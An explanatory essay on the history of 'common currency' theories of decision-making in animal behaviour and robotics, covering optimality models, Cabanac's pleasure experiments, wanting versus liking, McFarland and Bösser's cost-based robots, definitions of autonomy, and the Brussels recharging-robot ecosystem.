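On all three days, the best policy is to feed in the open with one unit of reserve and under cover with two or three. The table also gives a cost function. With three days left, a bird loses 0.20 expected young when it drops from three units to two, another 0.28 when it drops from two to one, and the remaining 3.42 when it drops from one to zero. The cost rises faster as the reserve shrinks and becomes very steep at the lethal boundary, where the quadratic function is too shallow. The calculation derives this shape from the risks of starvation and attack, so the biologist does not have to choose a curve.

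The cost of the same deficit also changes with time, which a fixed cost function cannot represent. Dropping from three units to two costs 0.20 young with three days left but nothing with one day left, because the bird will not live on its reserves long enough to need the third unit.

Such a model answers the circularity objection better than refitting does. Its values do not come from the birds' choices, so it can be tested against those choices. If birds with two units regularly fed in the open, the biologist could not simply increase the cost of hunger to make the model fit. Either one of the estimates would be wrong or the model would be missing something that matters to the birds, and new measurements could check both possibilities.

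The measurements are hard to get. A biologist needs to know how often hawks kill birds in the open and how reserves affect breeding, and a more realistic model would need many more such figures. A common scale would be most useful for conflicts between very different activities, such as feeding, mating and avoiding predators, but Spurrett counts the division of effort between them among the areas where biologists have had least success in relating behaviour to fitness.

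### Models without internal states

Grafen had a different complaint about the models of McFarland and Houston and of Houston and McNamara. These models usually assume what the animal is maximising and are used to test whether its behaviour achieves that. This is little help to someone studying the welfare of farmed mink, whose breeding the farmer controls. A welfare researcher may want to find out how important play is to a mink without knowing how play contributes to fitness.

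The earlier models also require internal states. Hunger suits them well because a researcher can roughly measure it by how much an animal eats when food is unlimited. The deficit for play or sleep is much harder to define. A model built on deficits may therefore favour the needs that are easiest to define.

Welfare researchers had instead borrowed a model of shoppers from economics. Cooper and Mason, for example, varied the weight of the doors through which mink reached different activities, and treated the weight as a price. But a shopper pays for each unit bought, whereas a mink pushes the door once per visit, however long it stays. Half an hour of eating takes one push in a single session and three in ten-minute bouts. The shopper in the model also has a fixed budget, and there is no reason to expect a mink to keep its total door-pushing constant.

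Grafen therefore proposed a model of repeating sequences. Each activity has one function for the benefit of doing it for a given time and another for the benefit of going without it for a given time. The second is negative for feeding, since the stomach empties between meals. An activity's benefits from all its bouts and gaps determine its benefit rate over the whole cycle, and a utility function combines the rates of all the activities. The animal chooses the order and length of its activities to maximise utility. At the best sequence, moving a small amount of time from one bout to the next does not change utility.

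This avoids having to define a deficit for play, because the model uses the time since the animal last played instead. But time is sometimes a poor substitute. If saltier food made a mink thirstier, a model with internal states would need only a new position for the animal on the water axis, while Grafen's would need new functions. His model also doesn't specify what the animal maximises, so the circularity objection applies to it too. In the worked example, Grafen chose the functions himself and left inferring them from data for later.

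### Good fits and hidden mechanisms

A cost function that predicts an animal's choices in new situations is an ultimate currency. Inverse optimality by itself gives a scale of what the individual chooses. Houston and McNamara's method can provide evidence for a scale of fitness if the animal behaves as the calculation predicts. Neither identifies the process inside the animal that produces its choices.

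Marshall and colleagues' simulations show how far apart the pattern and the process can be. Their simulated animal has a deficit *x* and a motivation *v* for each of two activities, and it always moves towards the activity with the higher motivation. The first motivation changes at the rate

*c*₁ × (rate of change of *x*₁) + *c*₂*x*₁ + *c*₃*v*₁ + *c*₄*v*₂,

and the second follows the same rule with the numbers exchanged. When *c*₄ is negative, each motivation suppresses the other. The researchers varied the strength of these influences, the travel time between food and water and the chance that something would interrupt the animal. They scored each run by the sum of the squared deficits at the interruption.

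The simulated animals with the best scores consistently had motivations that suppressed each other faster than each decayed by itself. This kept one motivation high and the other low, so the animal travelled less. Settings of this kind came within 3% of the best score found, while the best and worst settings overall differed by more than 12% on average. The researchers, not the simulated animal, calculate the sum of the squares after the run is over.

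Observing behaviour more closely may not reveal the mechanism either. Houston and Sumida proposed in 1985 that an activity strengthens its own motivation once it starts. In an earlier model by Ludlow, the current activity inhibits all the others until one becomes strong enough to take over. Both models reproduce what animals do after an interruption, and they behave so similarly that it is hard to tell them apart from behaviour alone. Marshall and colleagues' model animal does compare two motivations on one scale, which might count as a simple proximal currency, but the evidence for that is in its equations, not its score.

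## Cabanac's theory that pleasure is the common currency, 1971–1992

The equations of Marshall and colleagues' simulated animal do not require its motivations to feel like anything. Michel Cabanac believed that in people and many animals the quantities compared are feelings. He accepted McFarland and Sibly's premise that an animal has to rank its needs because they compete for one final common path. In a chapter that Kringelbach and Berridge (2010) published in *Pleasures of the Brain*, he recalled his excitement at reading their 1975 paper, which seemed to him to join biology to economics. He also thought the paper described from outside how an animal ranks its needs but left out the mental process that does the ranking. By then Cabanac had spent several years studying pleasure as a candidate for that process.

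### One stimulus, pleasant or unpleasant

In 1971, Cabanac argued that the pleasantness of a stimulus depends on the state of the body. A hungry person finds the first sweet delicious but not the eleventh, although the two are chemically identical. The pleasure returns when the person is hungry again. Cabanac called this change alliesthesia. The sweets taste sweet throughout, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives such cases as a reason to doubt that pleasure is a sensation, as sweetness is.

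Temperature is the neatest example. In a study Mower published in 1976, a man rated warm and cold stimuli that touched his left hand for 30 seconds each. He did this when his body was too cold, too hot and at its normal temperature. Cabanac simplified the results as follows.

| Body temperature | Cold stimulus | Tepid stimulus | Hot stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | Unpleasant | Indifferent | Pleasant |
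| Normal | Unpleasant | Indifferent | Unpleasant |
| Too high | Pleasant | Indifferent | Unpleasant |

When the man's body temperature was normal, he found stimuli unpleasant only if they were extreme enough to cause pain, and he was indifferent to the rest. He felt pleasure only when a stimulus helped to correct a deficit. Cabanac concluded that pleasure is necessarily temporary, because the stimulus removes the need that made it pleasant. He regarded comfort, which can last, as a state of indifference.

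The pattern resembles the slope of McFarland and Sibly's cost curve, which is steep at a large deficit and flat at the ideal state. At a normal temperature, a little warming or cooling hardly changes the cost, and the man was indifferent to both. So if pleasure follows anything in the theory, it is the rate at which the cost is falling. An animal in a terrible state could still feel intense pleasure as it started to recover.

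Pleasure depends on the deficit measured from the body's own set point. At the onset of a fever the set point rises, so a person whose temperature is normal or even high feels cold and enjoys a blanket. Food seems to work similarly. Sugar normally becomes less pleasant as people fill up, but this change disappeared in people who had lost weight by dieting and came back when they regained it. In *Sensory pleasure*, Cabanac (1979) described pleasure as the sign of a useful stimulus and displeasure as a sign of danger, with the nervous system judging both relative to the set point. The reference to the set point is needed because some of the dieters may have been healthier at the lower weight, yet sugar stayed pleasant as they filled up. In McFarland's terms, pleasure would follow the goal function rather than the cost function.

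Following pleasure can still be an efficient way to regulate the body. An overheated person who puts one hand in stirred water at 20°C because it feels good can lose as much as 70 watts of heat through that hand, about as much as the whole body produces at rest.

### From sensation to a common currency

The argument of *Pleasure: the common currency* (1992) begins with alliesthesia. Pleasure marks a stimulus as useful and moves the animal towards it, so an animal that maximises pleasure within one need, such as warmth, will tend to do what its body requires. Cabanac then took McFarland and Sibly's premise that behaviours have to compete with one another, and applied it to play and company as well as to warmth and food. Since pleasure already drives the behaviours that serve the body, he inferred that it is the common currency for all of them. He suggested that a trade-off is simply a choice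 of the greatest total pleasure.

The last inference is the weakest. Pleasure could drive both eating and seeking warmth without being the scale on which the brain compares them. Each pleasure might contribute to some further signal that isn't felt, and fear or habit might affect that signal directly. Spurrett lists pleasure and pain as just one of many different proposals scientists have made for the common currency.

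Cabanac also gave an evolutionary reason for his view. He argued that an animal without pleasure would have to store an enormous number of reflexes, one for every useful or harmful stimulus, whereas an animal with pleasure can use one flexible rule. This is close to Sripada's "How else?" argument and has the same limit. A single scale would save just as much storage even if the animal didn't feel it.

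Cabanac explained why people accept something unpleasant by adding pleasures and displeasures together, counting displeasure as negative. Suppose a person rates a video game at +60 and the chill of the room at −20. The total is +40, so it is worth staying to play. If the room gets colder and the rating for the chill falls to −55, the total is still +5, but at −65 it is −5 and the person should leave. If the game were dull, the person would leave well before the room got that cold.

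### Do separate ratings predict the choice?

An experiment could prove this rule wrong, so it does more than restate what people do. An experimenter asks people to rate each experience alone, then adds the ratings before offering the two together. If people leave while the total is clearly positive, or stay long after it has become negative, the prediction is wrong. Unlike inverse optimality, this method measures the exchange rate before anyone makes the choice.

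Cabanac ran the video game test much as in the example. People first rated the pleasure of playing, then sat in a room while he cooled it and rated how unpleasant it became. Finally, they played while the room cooled. Salon's *The point of pleasure* (2004) reported his finding that they stopped as soon as the displeasure outweighed the pleasure of the game. He told the magazine that pleasure allows people to make "any, and I mean any, decision in our lives", a claim far broader than a test of one game and one source of discomfort could establish.

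Other experiments set bodily needs against each other. In 1983, Cabanac and Leblanc studied a conflict between fatigue and cold. This pair is awkward because exercise that tires a person also provides warmth. Cabanac later reported that in this conflict, and in others involving taste, people chose what maximised the sum of the two ratings. The choices were also physiologically useful, as his theory required. This leaves open a rival explanation, that the body's regulation determines the choice and the ratings merely follow it.

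Cabanac (1986), in *Money versus pain*, paid ten healthy men to hold a sitting position against a wall without a seat, which soon makes the thighs hurt. In five of each man's six sessions, he earned 0.2, 0.5, 1.25, 3.125 or 7.8125 French francs for every 20 seconds, and in the other he received a lump sum. The men began to report pain after about 15 seconds on average, and their pain ratings then rose linearly with time. The time they held out rose with the logarithm of the pay rate. Each rate was two and a half times the one below it, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 francs added about as much time as a rise from 3.125 to 7.8125.

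If a man stops when the pain of continuing outweighs the pleasure of the pay, these results imply that the pleasure of money also rises with its logarithm. Cabanac concluded that money lost utility when set against pain. But he inferred this from how long the men endured, so the experiment measured an exchange rate between money and pain more than it tested whether one exists. The curve may also flatten because muscles eventually give way, whatever the rate of pay.

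Adding the ratings also raises a measurement problem. Ten points of chill can cancel ten points of enjoyment only if a point means the same amount on both scales and zero is the boundary between pleasant and unpleasant. Cabanac said in 2010 that pleasure can be quantified, but "not parametrically". He seems to have meant that the numbers lack the fixed units of a physical measurement, yet adding ratings as he did requires something close to such units. A few successful predictions with small groups are not good evidence that people's ratings are regular enough to add, though a long run of them would be, despite the theoretical doubts.

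Ratings may also change when the two experiences occur together. In *Subjective utility moderates bidirectional effects of conflicting motivations on pain perception*, volunteers could accept a reward along with a painful electric stimulus, or refuse both. Those who accepted felt the stimulus as less intense, and those who refused felt it as more intense, but only when the conflict between reward and pain was strong. The effect was larger in people who valued money more highly relative to pain. A rating of pain taken alone would therefore be least reliable in close decisions, where the theory's predictions depend most on accurate ratings. The volunteers rated intensity, though, and unpleasantness may not change by the same amount.

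In *Decision making*, Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007) extended the tests to social and political problems. Participants rated how pleasant it was to read various decisions, then later chose among the same decisions in a multiple-choice questionnaire. They mostly chose what they had rated as pleasant, though this tendency was weaker in people who took their time than in those who answered quickly. People told to pick the most rational answers chose less pleasant ones than people who answered spontaneously. When the researchers shuffled the items, participants picked different ones, but their choices were as pleasant overall.

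The ratings are hard to interpret in this case. A person who agrees with a policy will probably find it pleasant to read about, so agreement could produce both the rating and the choice. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the cold room. Someone asked how unpleasant the cold has become may answer partly by noticing how much they want to leave. The rating would then predict when they leave even if the unpleasantness didn't cause them to leave.

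### Choice as a measure of pleasure in animals

Rats can't rate their pleasure, so Cabanac measured it by their choices. His rats would leave a warm place and go into the cold for palatable food. On his theory, the pleasure of the food outweighed the displeasure of the cold. The human experiments were informative because people gave separate ratings before choosing, but there were no such ratings for the rats' food and cold. If whatever a rat chooses counts as more pleasant, then the rat maximises pleasure by definition, as would any machine that left its work to recharge.

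Even if an experimenter found how much cold a rat would accept for each of several foods, and correctly predicted its choices among them from that, the rat might still be comparing its options by something other than how they feel.

Cabanac's belief that pleasure first appeared in the amniotes, the group that includes reptiles, birds and mammals, is another reason for caution. Fish are not amniotes, but the sticklebacks described earlier gave up richer feeding after seeing a model of a predator. If Cabanac was right, an animal can trade food against safety without pleasure.

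Behavioural measures can also disagree with one another. *Assessing reward preference using operant behavior in male and female mice* reports that mice had consistent preferences among several kinds of food pellet. These preferences predicted how much the mice ate when food took little effort, but not how hard they worked when each pellet took more effort than the last. In that test, they could work harder for a pellet they preferred less. The paper suggests several possible reasons, including differences in how the body processes the pellets. A researcher who equates pleasure with choice has no obvious way to decide which test measures pleasure.

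### Wanting without liking

One suggested explanation for the mice comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who separates "liking", the pleasure reaction to a reward, from "wanting", the motivation to pursue it. The two usually go together, but experimenters can change one without the other. In rats, opioid drugs delivered to small areas of the brain increase liking for sweet tastes, while the brain chemical dopamine is more involved in wanting. In people, dopamine has at most a weak effect on ratings of pleasure.

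If wanting selects the action, an animal may fail to choose what it would enjoy most. This seems to happen in addiction, where people can crave a drug intensely while getting little pleasure from it. Habitual users will even keep working for injections so weak that they cannot reliably report whether the solution contained the drug. The objection also weakens one of Cabanac's main pieces of evidence about animals, Shizgal and Conover's finding that sugar and electrical stimulation of the brain activate the same area in rats. Cabanac cited this as a sign that the two rewards share a currency of pleasure. In Berridge's view, many of the electrodes once thought to cause pleasure probably do not, so the shared signal might be one of wanting.

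Berridge's method offers a way to study liking apart from choice. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and reject bitter ones with a different set of movements. They normally reject a very salty solution, but rats deprived of salt accept it the first time they taste it, before they could have learned that it helps. This looks like alliesthesia in an animal. But Berridge thinks liking reactions can occur without awareness, whereas Cabanac held that pleasure is always conscious. Lip-licking would therefore not be enough to establish pleasure in Cabanac's sense.

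Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine offer the best reply in defence of pleasure's role. Their idea came from a holiday in Sicily, where Dickinson tried watermelon and loved it, then was sick that evening from drinking too much red wine. A few days later he eagerly went looking for more watermelon, but it disgusted him when he tasted it. Being sick had given him an aversion to watermelon, yet he had still wanted it until he tasted it again.

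Dickinson and Balleine repeated the episode with thirsty rats, which learned in one session to press a lever for a new sugar solution and then received a mild toxin that made them ill. When the rats next had access to the lever, with no solution to taste, they pressed as readily as before. A second group tasted the solution again in a different cage before this test and was reluctant to press. These rats had learned that the solution was no longer worth having by tasting it and feeling sick. Dickinson and Balleine concluded that conscious pleasure and disgust connect the body's reactions to an animal's goals. Liking could likewise set the value that later drives wanting, and the two could differ when that value was out of date.

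Hunger works similarly. Rats trained to press for a new food while hungry keep pressing at the same rate when full, unless they have already eaten that food on a full stomach. Under the cue × deficit rule, they would press less as soon as they were full. The rule may describe eating and drinking better than it describes learned actions that lead to food or water.

The reply keeps a role for pleasure but gives up part of Cabanac's theory. Cabanac held that an animal compares pleasures to decide what to do at each moment, whereas in Dickinson and Balleine's account, pleasure and disgust set values in advance, which the animal may act on without feeling either. Their experiment leaves open whether the feeling is necessary. The rats had to taste the sugar again before its value changed, but an unfelt signal from the same taste could have caused the change. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic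 quality or reward?*, gave a robot a simulated pleasure signal that influences its decisions.

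## McFarland and Bösser's theory of rational animals and robots, 1989–1993

McFarland and Bösser judged whether behaviour was intelligent only by its outcome. In their view, it made no difference whether a feeling of pleasure, a reflex or a computer program produced the behaviour. One of the models in their 1993 book is the hearing of moths. Some moths have only one or two sound-sensitive cells in each ear, yet these are enough to make the moth turn away from a hunting bat.

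McFarland had prepared for the book with essays in a 1989 debate about goals and two papers in *International Studies in the Philosophy of Science*: *Defining motivation and cognition in animals* (1991) and *Animals as cost-based robots* (1992). The second paper's title summarizes the book's comparison of an animal to a robot built to keep its costs low.

In Times Higher Education's *Tin men in pinnies* (1995), the Edinburgh roboticist Benedict St Johnston traced the book's theory to the view that intelligence belongs to behaviour in a particular environment, not to the system that produces the behaviour. A house-cleaning robot therefore needs no sophisticated reasoning if simple skills, well adapted to the house, get the work done. Its main problem is deciding which skill to use and when. McFarland and Bösser's solution was to have the robot continually reassess the costs and benefits of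 each activity, much as an animal does under the 1976 rule.

### Rational behaviour and rational thought

McFarland and Bösser distinguished rational behaviour from the reasoning that people ordinarily have in mind when they call a decision rational. Rational behaviour, in their sense, is consistent with maximising something, such as utility or the number of surviving young. A rational process is reasoning that leads to a choice, as when someone compares rents and journeys to work before choosing a flat. The single-celled *Stentor* can behave rationally without such a process, while a chess player who reasons carefully may still lose because they misremember where a bishop stands.

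John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what makes an agent's preferences consistent when outcomes are uncertain. Wahde lists four conditions in *Utility and rational decision-making*. The agent must be able to rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them, and its rankings must not form a cycle. If it prefers one outcome to another, that preference must not reverse when each is mixed with the same chance of a third outcome. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be better than B, and another must be worse.

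An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it had given each outcome a number and were maximising the probability-weighted average. These numbers are an ultimate currency. The theorem guarantees that they exist, but the agent need not contain them.

The last condition has the odd implication that a person who prefers two dollars to one, and one dollar to death, must accept some tiny risk of death for the extra dollar. Wahde doubts that people would take such a bet, but points out that they risk their lives whenever they drive somewhere to save time. An agent that gave death an infinite cost would behave even more strangely. It would put all its effort into reducing the risk of dying, and would never accept the slightest extra risk in order to work or breed.

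Rational behaviour can still be disastrous, because an agent may consistently maximise the wrong thing. Wahde therefore calls behaviour "intelligent" only if evolution or learning has shaped the agent's utility function well.

### The cost function and the goal function

McFarland and Bösser's theory uses two functions where an economist would usually use one. The cost function measures real harm and depends on the environment, while the goal function determines what the individual does and depends on the agent. One can therefore change without the other. For example, a drought changes how harmful thirst is within weeks, but an animal born before the drought may still weight water as its ancestors did.

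For example, an animal whose ancestors lived beside a river might have a goal function that weights food and water equally. It now lives in dry country, where a water deficit does four times as much harm as a food deficit of the same size. With the quadratic cost used earlier, the real cost is the square of the food deficit plus four times the square of the water deficit. The animal starts with a food deficit of 9 and a water deficit of 6, and it can reduce either deficit by 1 each hour.

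The animal follows its goal function and eats for three hours until the deficits are equal, then alternates. After five hours both deficits are 5 and the real cost is 25 + 100 = 125. An animal with the correct weights would drink first. After five hours its deficits would be 8 for food and 2 for water, and its cost would be 64 + 16 = 80. The first animal's choices are consistent, but it is more likely to die of thirst.

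The human taste for sugar and fat is an example of the same mismatch. Read the Sequences' *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* explains that this taste led people 50,000 years ago to calories, which were scarce. Calories are now so plentiful in rich countries that they do harm, but ice cream tastes as good as ever. People also do not notice by taste that bread lacks nutrients their ancestors reliably got from leaves and nuts, so following the old goal function now leads to poorer health.

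Natural selection brings the two functions closer together because animals whose goal functions better match the real costs tend to leave more young. This takes generations and requires inherited differences in goal functions. A robot's designer has to do this by estimating the costs of the robot's environment and building in a matching goal function.

St Johnston reports that the 1993 book explains how to combine a utility function for each activity into one goal function, and how to tell whether the resulting behaviour will be stable. Its example is a robot that divides its time between recharging, washing and putting away the dishes, cleaning the floors and cleaning the windows. Even with four activities, the goal function is complicated and slow to compute. McFarland and Bösser accepted that a robot could consider only a few activities at once and proposed a review procedure to shorten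 the list. St Johnston complained that they never explained how it would work. This omission matters because the procedure could discard the best activity before the robot compared it with the others.

St Johnston also objected that the design left the hardest problems unsolved. To decide whether to wash up, the robot had to detect dirty plates, and computer vision in 1995 could not reliably tell a plate from other objects in a real kitchen. Getting back to the charger was also difficult. He thought the design would have been more convincing if the robot could also consider the cost of getting lost or of trying to wash a paper plate. These are fair criticisms of a robot design, but they weaken the theory less, since both costs could be included in the goal function if someone could estimate them.

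The main difficulty is estimating the utilities. According to Wahde, assigning them by hand becomes unmanageable beyond a few activities, because the designer has to consider how useful each activity would be in every relevant situation. Wahde and his co-workers used evolutionary algorithms instead. These try many candidate utility functions, keep the more successful ones and vary them to make the next set. The designer no longer has to choose the weights, but someone still has to decide what counts as success.

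### Fitness and success in the market

McFarland and Bösser argued that evolution acts as a designer, and that designing robots for a competitive market is an evolutionary process. In their account, a type of robot persists if enough customers buy it, just as a type of animal persists if its members leave enough young. A robot's costs are therefore whatever would make customers dissatisfied, which might include dirty plates, a broken vase or a robot standing idle with a flat battery.

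Long life has no value in itself by either measure. Pacific salmon put everything into breeding once and die soon afterwards. A robot's owner may likewise do best by wearing it out.

Suppose a robot lasts 1,000 days and earns £60 a day if it works gently, but lasts 500 days and earns £80 a day if it works hard. If a new robot costs £10,000, that is £10 for each day of gentle work and £20 for each day of hard work, so hard work leaves the owner with £60 a day and gentle work with £50. If a new robot costs £30,000, gentle work leaves £30 a day and hard work £20. The right weight for wear and tear depends on the price of a replacement, which the robot cannot discover by monitoring its own condition, so its designer or owner has to build that weight into the goal function.

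Luc Steels, a roboticist in Brussels, used a different standard. In *When are robots intelligent autonomous agents?* (1995), he relates intelligence to whether a system's behaviour helps maintain the system itself. By that standard, a cheap robot that works until it breaks down behaves less intelligently than one that takes care of itself, even if the cheap robot earns its owner more.

The comparison between evolution and the market helps a designer decide what to measure, although St Johnston thought it unproductive. Wawerla later judged robots' decisions by economic success, where a biologist would have used reproductive success. The comparison is less useful for improving a design. A manufacturer can infer from poor sales that something is wrong, but not which weight in the goal function to change, and customers may have rejected the robot because they disliked its appearance. Designs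 also change differently in the two cases, because an engineer can anticipate a problem or copy a rival's solution and natural selection cannot.

### Self-sufficiency and autonomy

A self-sufficient agent meets its own essential needs over a long period in a given environment. Few customers would buy a cleaning robot that often needed rescuing. Wawerla calls a resource essential if the agent dies or stops working without it, and dispensable if the agent merely benefits from it. Food is essential and mates are dispensable, so an animal can be self-sufficient without reproducing.

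Self-sufficiency depends on the environment as much as on the agent. A solar-powered robot is self-sufficient in the Arctic summer even without clever behavior, but it would fail in the Arctic winter. A person without a spacesuit is not self-sufficient on Mars.

A working robot must also keep up with its work. Pfeifer and Scheier's textbook chapter *Embodied Cognitive Science* describes a robot that collects drink cans but spends so long at its charger that it can never clear the pile that builds up. They call this an irrecoverable deficit, and define a self-sufficient agent as one that can avoid such deficits.

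Sometimes a robot can't keep up with its work however it divides its time. If people drop 20 cans an hour and the robot collects 30 an hour while working, it has to work two-thirds of the time to keep up. If each hour of charging provides enough energy for only an hour and a half of work, the robot can work at most 60% of the time and collect an average of at most 18 cans an hour. The pile then grows by at least two cans an hour, whatever goal function the robot has. To keep up, the robot needs a better battery or a faster charger, or people have to drop fewer cans.

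For McFarland, autonomy is freedom from outside control. In a 1994 passage that Wawerla quotes, he says an autonomous agent must have some motivation and cognition, organised so that "an outside agent cannot obtain sufficient knowledge to control" it. Requiring motivation and cognition excludes machines that are merely unpredictable, such as a robot that moves at random.

Under this definition, an agent's autonomy depends on what others know about it. As Pfeifer and Scheier explain, someone who knew an agent's internal state, and the laws by which outside events change it, could steer the agent into any state they liked. Knowing less would give them less control, so autonomy comes in degrees, and the same agent can be more autonomous in relation to one person than to another. A household robot might be autonomous in relation to its owner but not to an engineer who can read its memory. A robot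 that learns from its own experience becomes harder to control, because it acquires a history that others have little access to.

The Mars Exploration Rovers were self-sufficient but not very autonomous. They collected their own solar energy but, according to Wawerla, moved only when mission control in California told them to. Wawerla thinks an agent cannot have a high degree of autonomy without self-sufficiency, because an agent that relies on someone else for fuel is under that person's control.

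Dependence does not always give that much control, though. A rider who provides a horse's food and shelter can lead it to water but may be unable to make it drink. Someone who refuses to refuel a robot can stop it, but cannot necessarily make it do a particular thing. Dependence limits an agent's freedom without giving an outsider the detailed knowledge that McFarland's definition requires for control.

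Many writers confuse autonomy with self-sufficiency. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no commonly accepted definition of autonomy in artificial life or the cognitive sciences, and observed that roboticists often use the word for a machine's self-sufficiency. One reason may be that the most appealing examples are both autonomous and self-sufficient. In 1961, the Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot called the Fungus Eater, which collects uranium ore on a distant planet and lives on a fungus that grows there. Nobody is there to refuel it, and it is too far away for remote control. Everything it does uses up fungus, including thinking about what to do.

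### McFarland's case against goals

The goal of collecting ore may belong only to the people who sent the Fungus Eater, and not to the robot itself. The essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* makes this point about a security robot that a government department has programmed to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. According to the essay, the goal was the department's and the robot only executes behaviour, although an observer might decide that the robot's goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world. *On representation, goals and cognition* (1995), which McFarland wrote with the philosopher Peter Lanz, similarly distinguishes between goals as they appear to the agent, the designer and the naive observer.

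Man Without Qualities' *Guilty Robots* (2009) summarises three ways a system can relate to a goal, which McFarland distinguished in his 2008 book on animal and robot minds. A goal-achieving system changes its behaviour once it reaches a certain state, as an electric kettle switches off when the water boils. A goal-seeking system moves towards a state that it does not represent internally, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. A goal-directed system uses an explicit internal representation of the goal to guide its behaviour. For instance, a robot might store an image of a tidy room and keep working until its camera view matched the image.

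McFarland objected to explaining animals as goal-directed systems. In the 1989 debate, he questioned whether the science of animal behaviour needed the idea of goal-directed or intentional behaviour at all. The debate grew out of seminars at Oxford, and Montefiore and Noble (1989) put his essay first in *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* because so much of the discussion had revolved around it. They also gave him the last chapter, although some participants thought his views "rather extreme".

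McFarland's argument begins with the cost function. To keep its costs low, an animal has to compare all the available activities as its condition and surroundings change. If an explicit goal guides its behaviour, however, its actions depend on the difference between the goal and the present state, and its other needs have no influence until it reaches the goal or gives up. Such an animal would often persist with an activity after another had become more valuable, so natural selection should favour a rival that kept comparing all the activities.

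A dishwashing robot shows the difference. It has 20 dirty plates to wash and an energy deficit of 4, and its battery is flat at a deficit of 12. Each minute it can either wash one plate, which adds half a unit to the deficit, or charge, which removes one unit. A quadratic cost function gives equal weight to a dirty plate and a unit of energy deficit.

Under the 1976 rule, washing initially scores 20 × 1 − 4 × ½ = 18 and charging scores 4, so the robot starts by washing plates. After eight minutes, it has 12 plates left and an energy deficit of 8. Washing now scores 12 × 1 − 8 × ½ = 8 and charging also scores 8, so the robot should start charging. A robot guided only by the goal of an empty sink would keep washing, and after 16 minutes its battery would be flat with four plates still dirty.

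According to *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals*, Alan Montefiore, one of the philosophers in the debate, argued that nobody can explain the meaningful use of language without the concepts of goals and intentions, and that these concepts are therefore important for understanding human behaviour. He and Noble used their own introduction as an example, since its first sentence states what they intended the book to do. This is a good reason to keep the concepts for people, but it does not refute McFarland's claim about other animals.

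Montefiore and Noble also report that the seminars found no way to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from other kinds by observation alone, however detailed. This would prevent McFarland from showing by observation that animals have no goals, though it might also seem to help him, because a distinction that nobody can observe is of little use to an ethologist.

Experiments can give better evidence here than observation. Dickinson and Balleine's rats, described earlier, became reluctant to press the lever once they had tasted the sugar solution again after their illness, even though pressing had never made them ill. If pressing had been a fixed habit, they would have kept doing it. This is good evidence that the rats represented what the lever would bring, and that the value of this outcome could change. So at least some animals seem to use explicit goals while still responding to changes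 in the goals' value.

### Planners that count costs

The dishwashing robot failed because its goal covered only the plates. An engineer could give it a planner, a program that works out a sequence of actions in advance, and have the planner account for the battery. Washing all 20 plates adds 10 to the energy deficit, which would raise it from 4 to 14. A three-minute charge at any point in the first 15 minutes would keep the deficit below 12 and let the robot finish the job.

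This plan has an advantage over the 1976 rule, which would send the robot back and forth between the sink and the charger. A planner can count the journeys before deciding, and it can take into account that someone else will need the charger later.

McFarland's objection is stronger once the robot starts to carry out its plan. If guests arrive with another stack of plates, or the battery drains faster than expected, the plan may no longer be suitable, and a robot that follows it to the end has the fault he described. The robot can avoid this by planning again whenever something important changes. But if it constantly revises its plan in light of all its costs, it is making continuous trade-offs, only over a longer period.

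Constant replanning may take too much computation. With four activities to choose from and ten decisions to make, there are more than a million possible sequences, whereas the 1976 rule compares four scores at each decision. Planners can use many shortcuts to avoid examining every sequence, but Wawerla still considers the amount of computation the main drawback of planning, and thinks the simple alternatives often fall short of the optimum. *Modeling Natural Action Selection*, the proceedings of a 2005 workshop, describes a similar range in artificial intelligence, from long chains of intentions that provably achieve a goal in the best way to programs that look up a response to the current situation.

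McFarland could reply that a planner that weighs every cost is not goal-directed in his sense, because no single end state guides it. That reply would save his argument but narrow it to a conflict between continuous trade-off and commitment to one end regardless of everything else. Whether the agent represents the end explicitly would then matter much less, because a robot with no representation of its goal can be just as inflexible if its program runs each activity to completion.

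Stubbornness does not always harm performance much, either. *Hierarchy and Sequence vs Full Parallelism in Action Selection* compares two control systems in Tyrrell's simulated world, where an artificial animal has to cope with many needs and dangers. One system, which had previously done best in that world, used all the available information. The other attended selectively. The comparison shows that an agent can ignore significant parts of its environment while it pursues more important goals and still be very successful. This does not refute the claim that an ideal agent would weigh everything, but it suggests that an agent that weighs less can do nearly as well, even in a complex and hostile environment.

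St Johnston complained that McFarland and Bösser did not support their theory with behaviour from any real robot, and that their book's only example of real robot behaviour was on its last page. That example illustrated emergent functionality, in which useful behaviour arises from simple processes interacting with the world, and no single process is responsible for it. He doubted that the theory could easily accommodate such behaviour, because a robot would have trouble working out the consequences of its activities in advance.

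## Robots that balance work and refuelling, 1994–1998

McFarland had been working with real robots since about 1990, when he and Luc Steels started a project at the artificial intelligence laboratory of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. They began by rebuilding Elmer and Elsie, two robot "turtles" made by Grey Walter, who pioneered the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. The Brussels versions were Lego robots that wandered around an arena, steered towards a light and slid into a charging station.

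Steels points out in *Intelligence with Representation* that such a robot has no reason to leave its charger, since staying there would keep it running for ever. McFarland's research on animals suggested a solution. He and Steels would design an environment in which a robot had to go out and work to have enough energy when it came back.

### The Brussels ecosystem

Steels described an arena based on this idea in *A case study in the behavior-oriented design of autonomous agents* (1994). It contained a charging station, some obstacles and several boxes with lamps inside. The station had two discs on poles. When a robot drove between them, rods at its top and bottom touched the discs and current flowed into its battery. The station gave off blue light and the boxes yellow. Each robot had filtered light sensors on both sides of its body, so it could steer towards either colour.

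The charging station and the lamps drew on the same constant supply of energy. When all the lamps were fully on, they drained the station. A robot could dim a lamp by knocking repeatedly against its box, which left more energy for charging. The lamp then slowly brightened again, so the robot had to return later. Steels compared charging to feeding, and dimming the lamps to an animal trying to rid itself of parasites.

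An example with invented numbers shows how work and fuel depend on each other. Suppose that 10 units of energy flow in each minute and that each of three bright lamps takes 3. Only 1 unit a minute is left for the station, so a robot that needs 60 units has to charge for an hour. If it dims two of the lamps completely, the station receives 7 units a minute. The work might use 20 units of the robot's own energy, raising its need to 80, but it can get these in about 11 minutes if the lamps stay dim. The work is well worth doing, but a robot with only 15 units left doesn't have enough energy to do it and has to charge slowly first.

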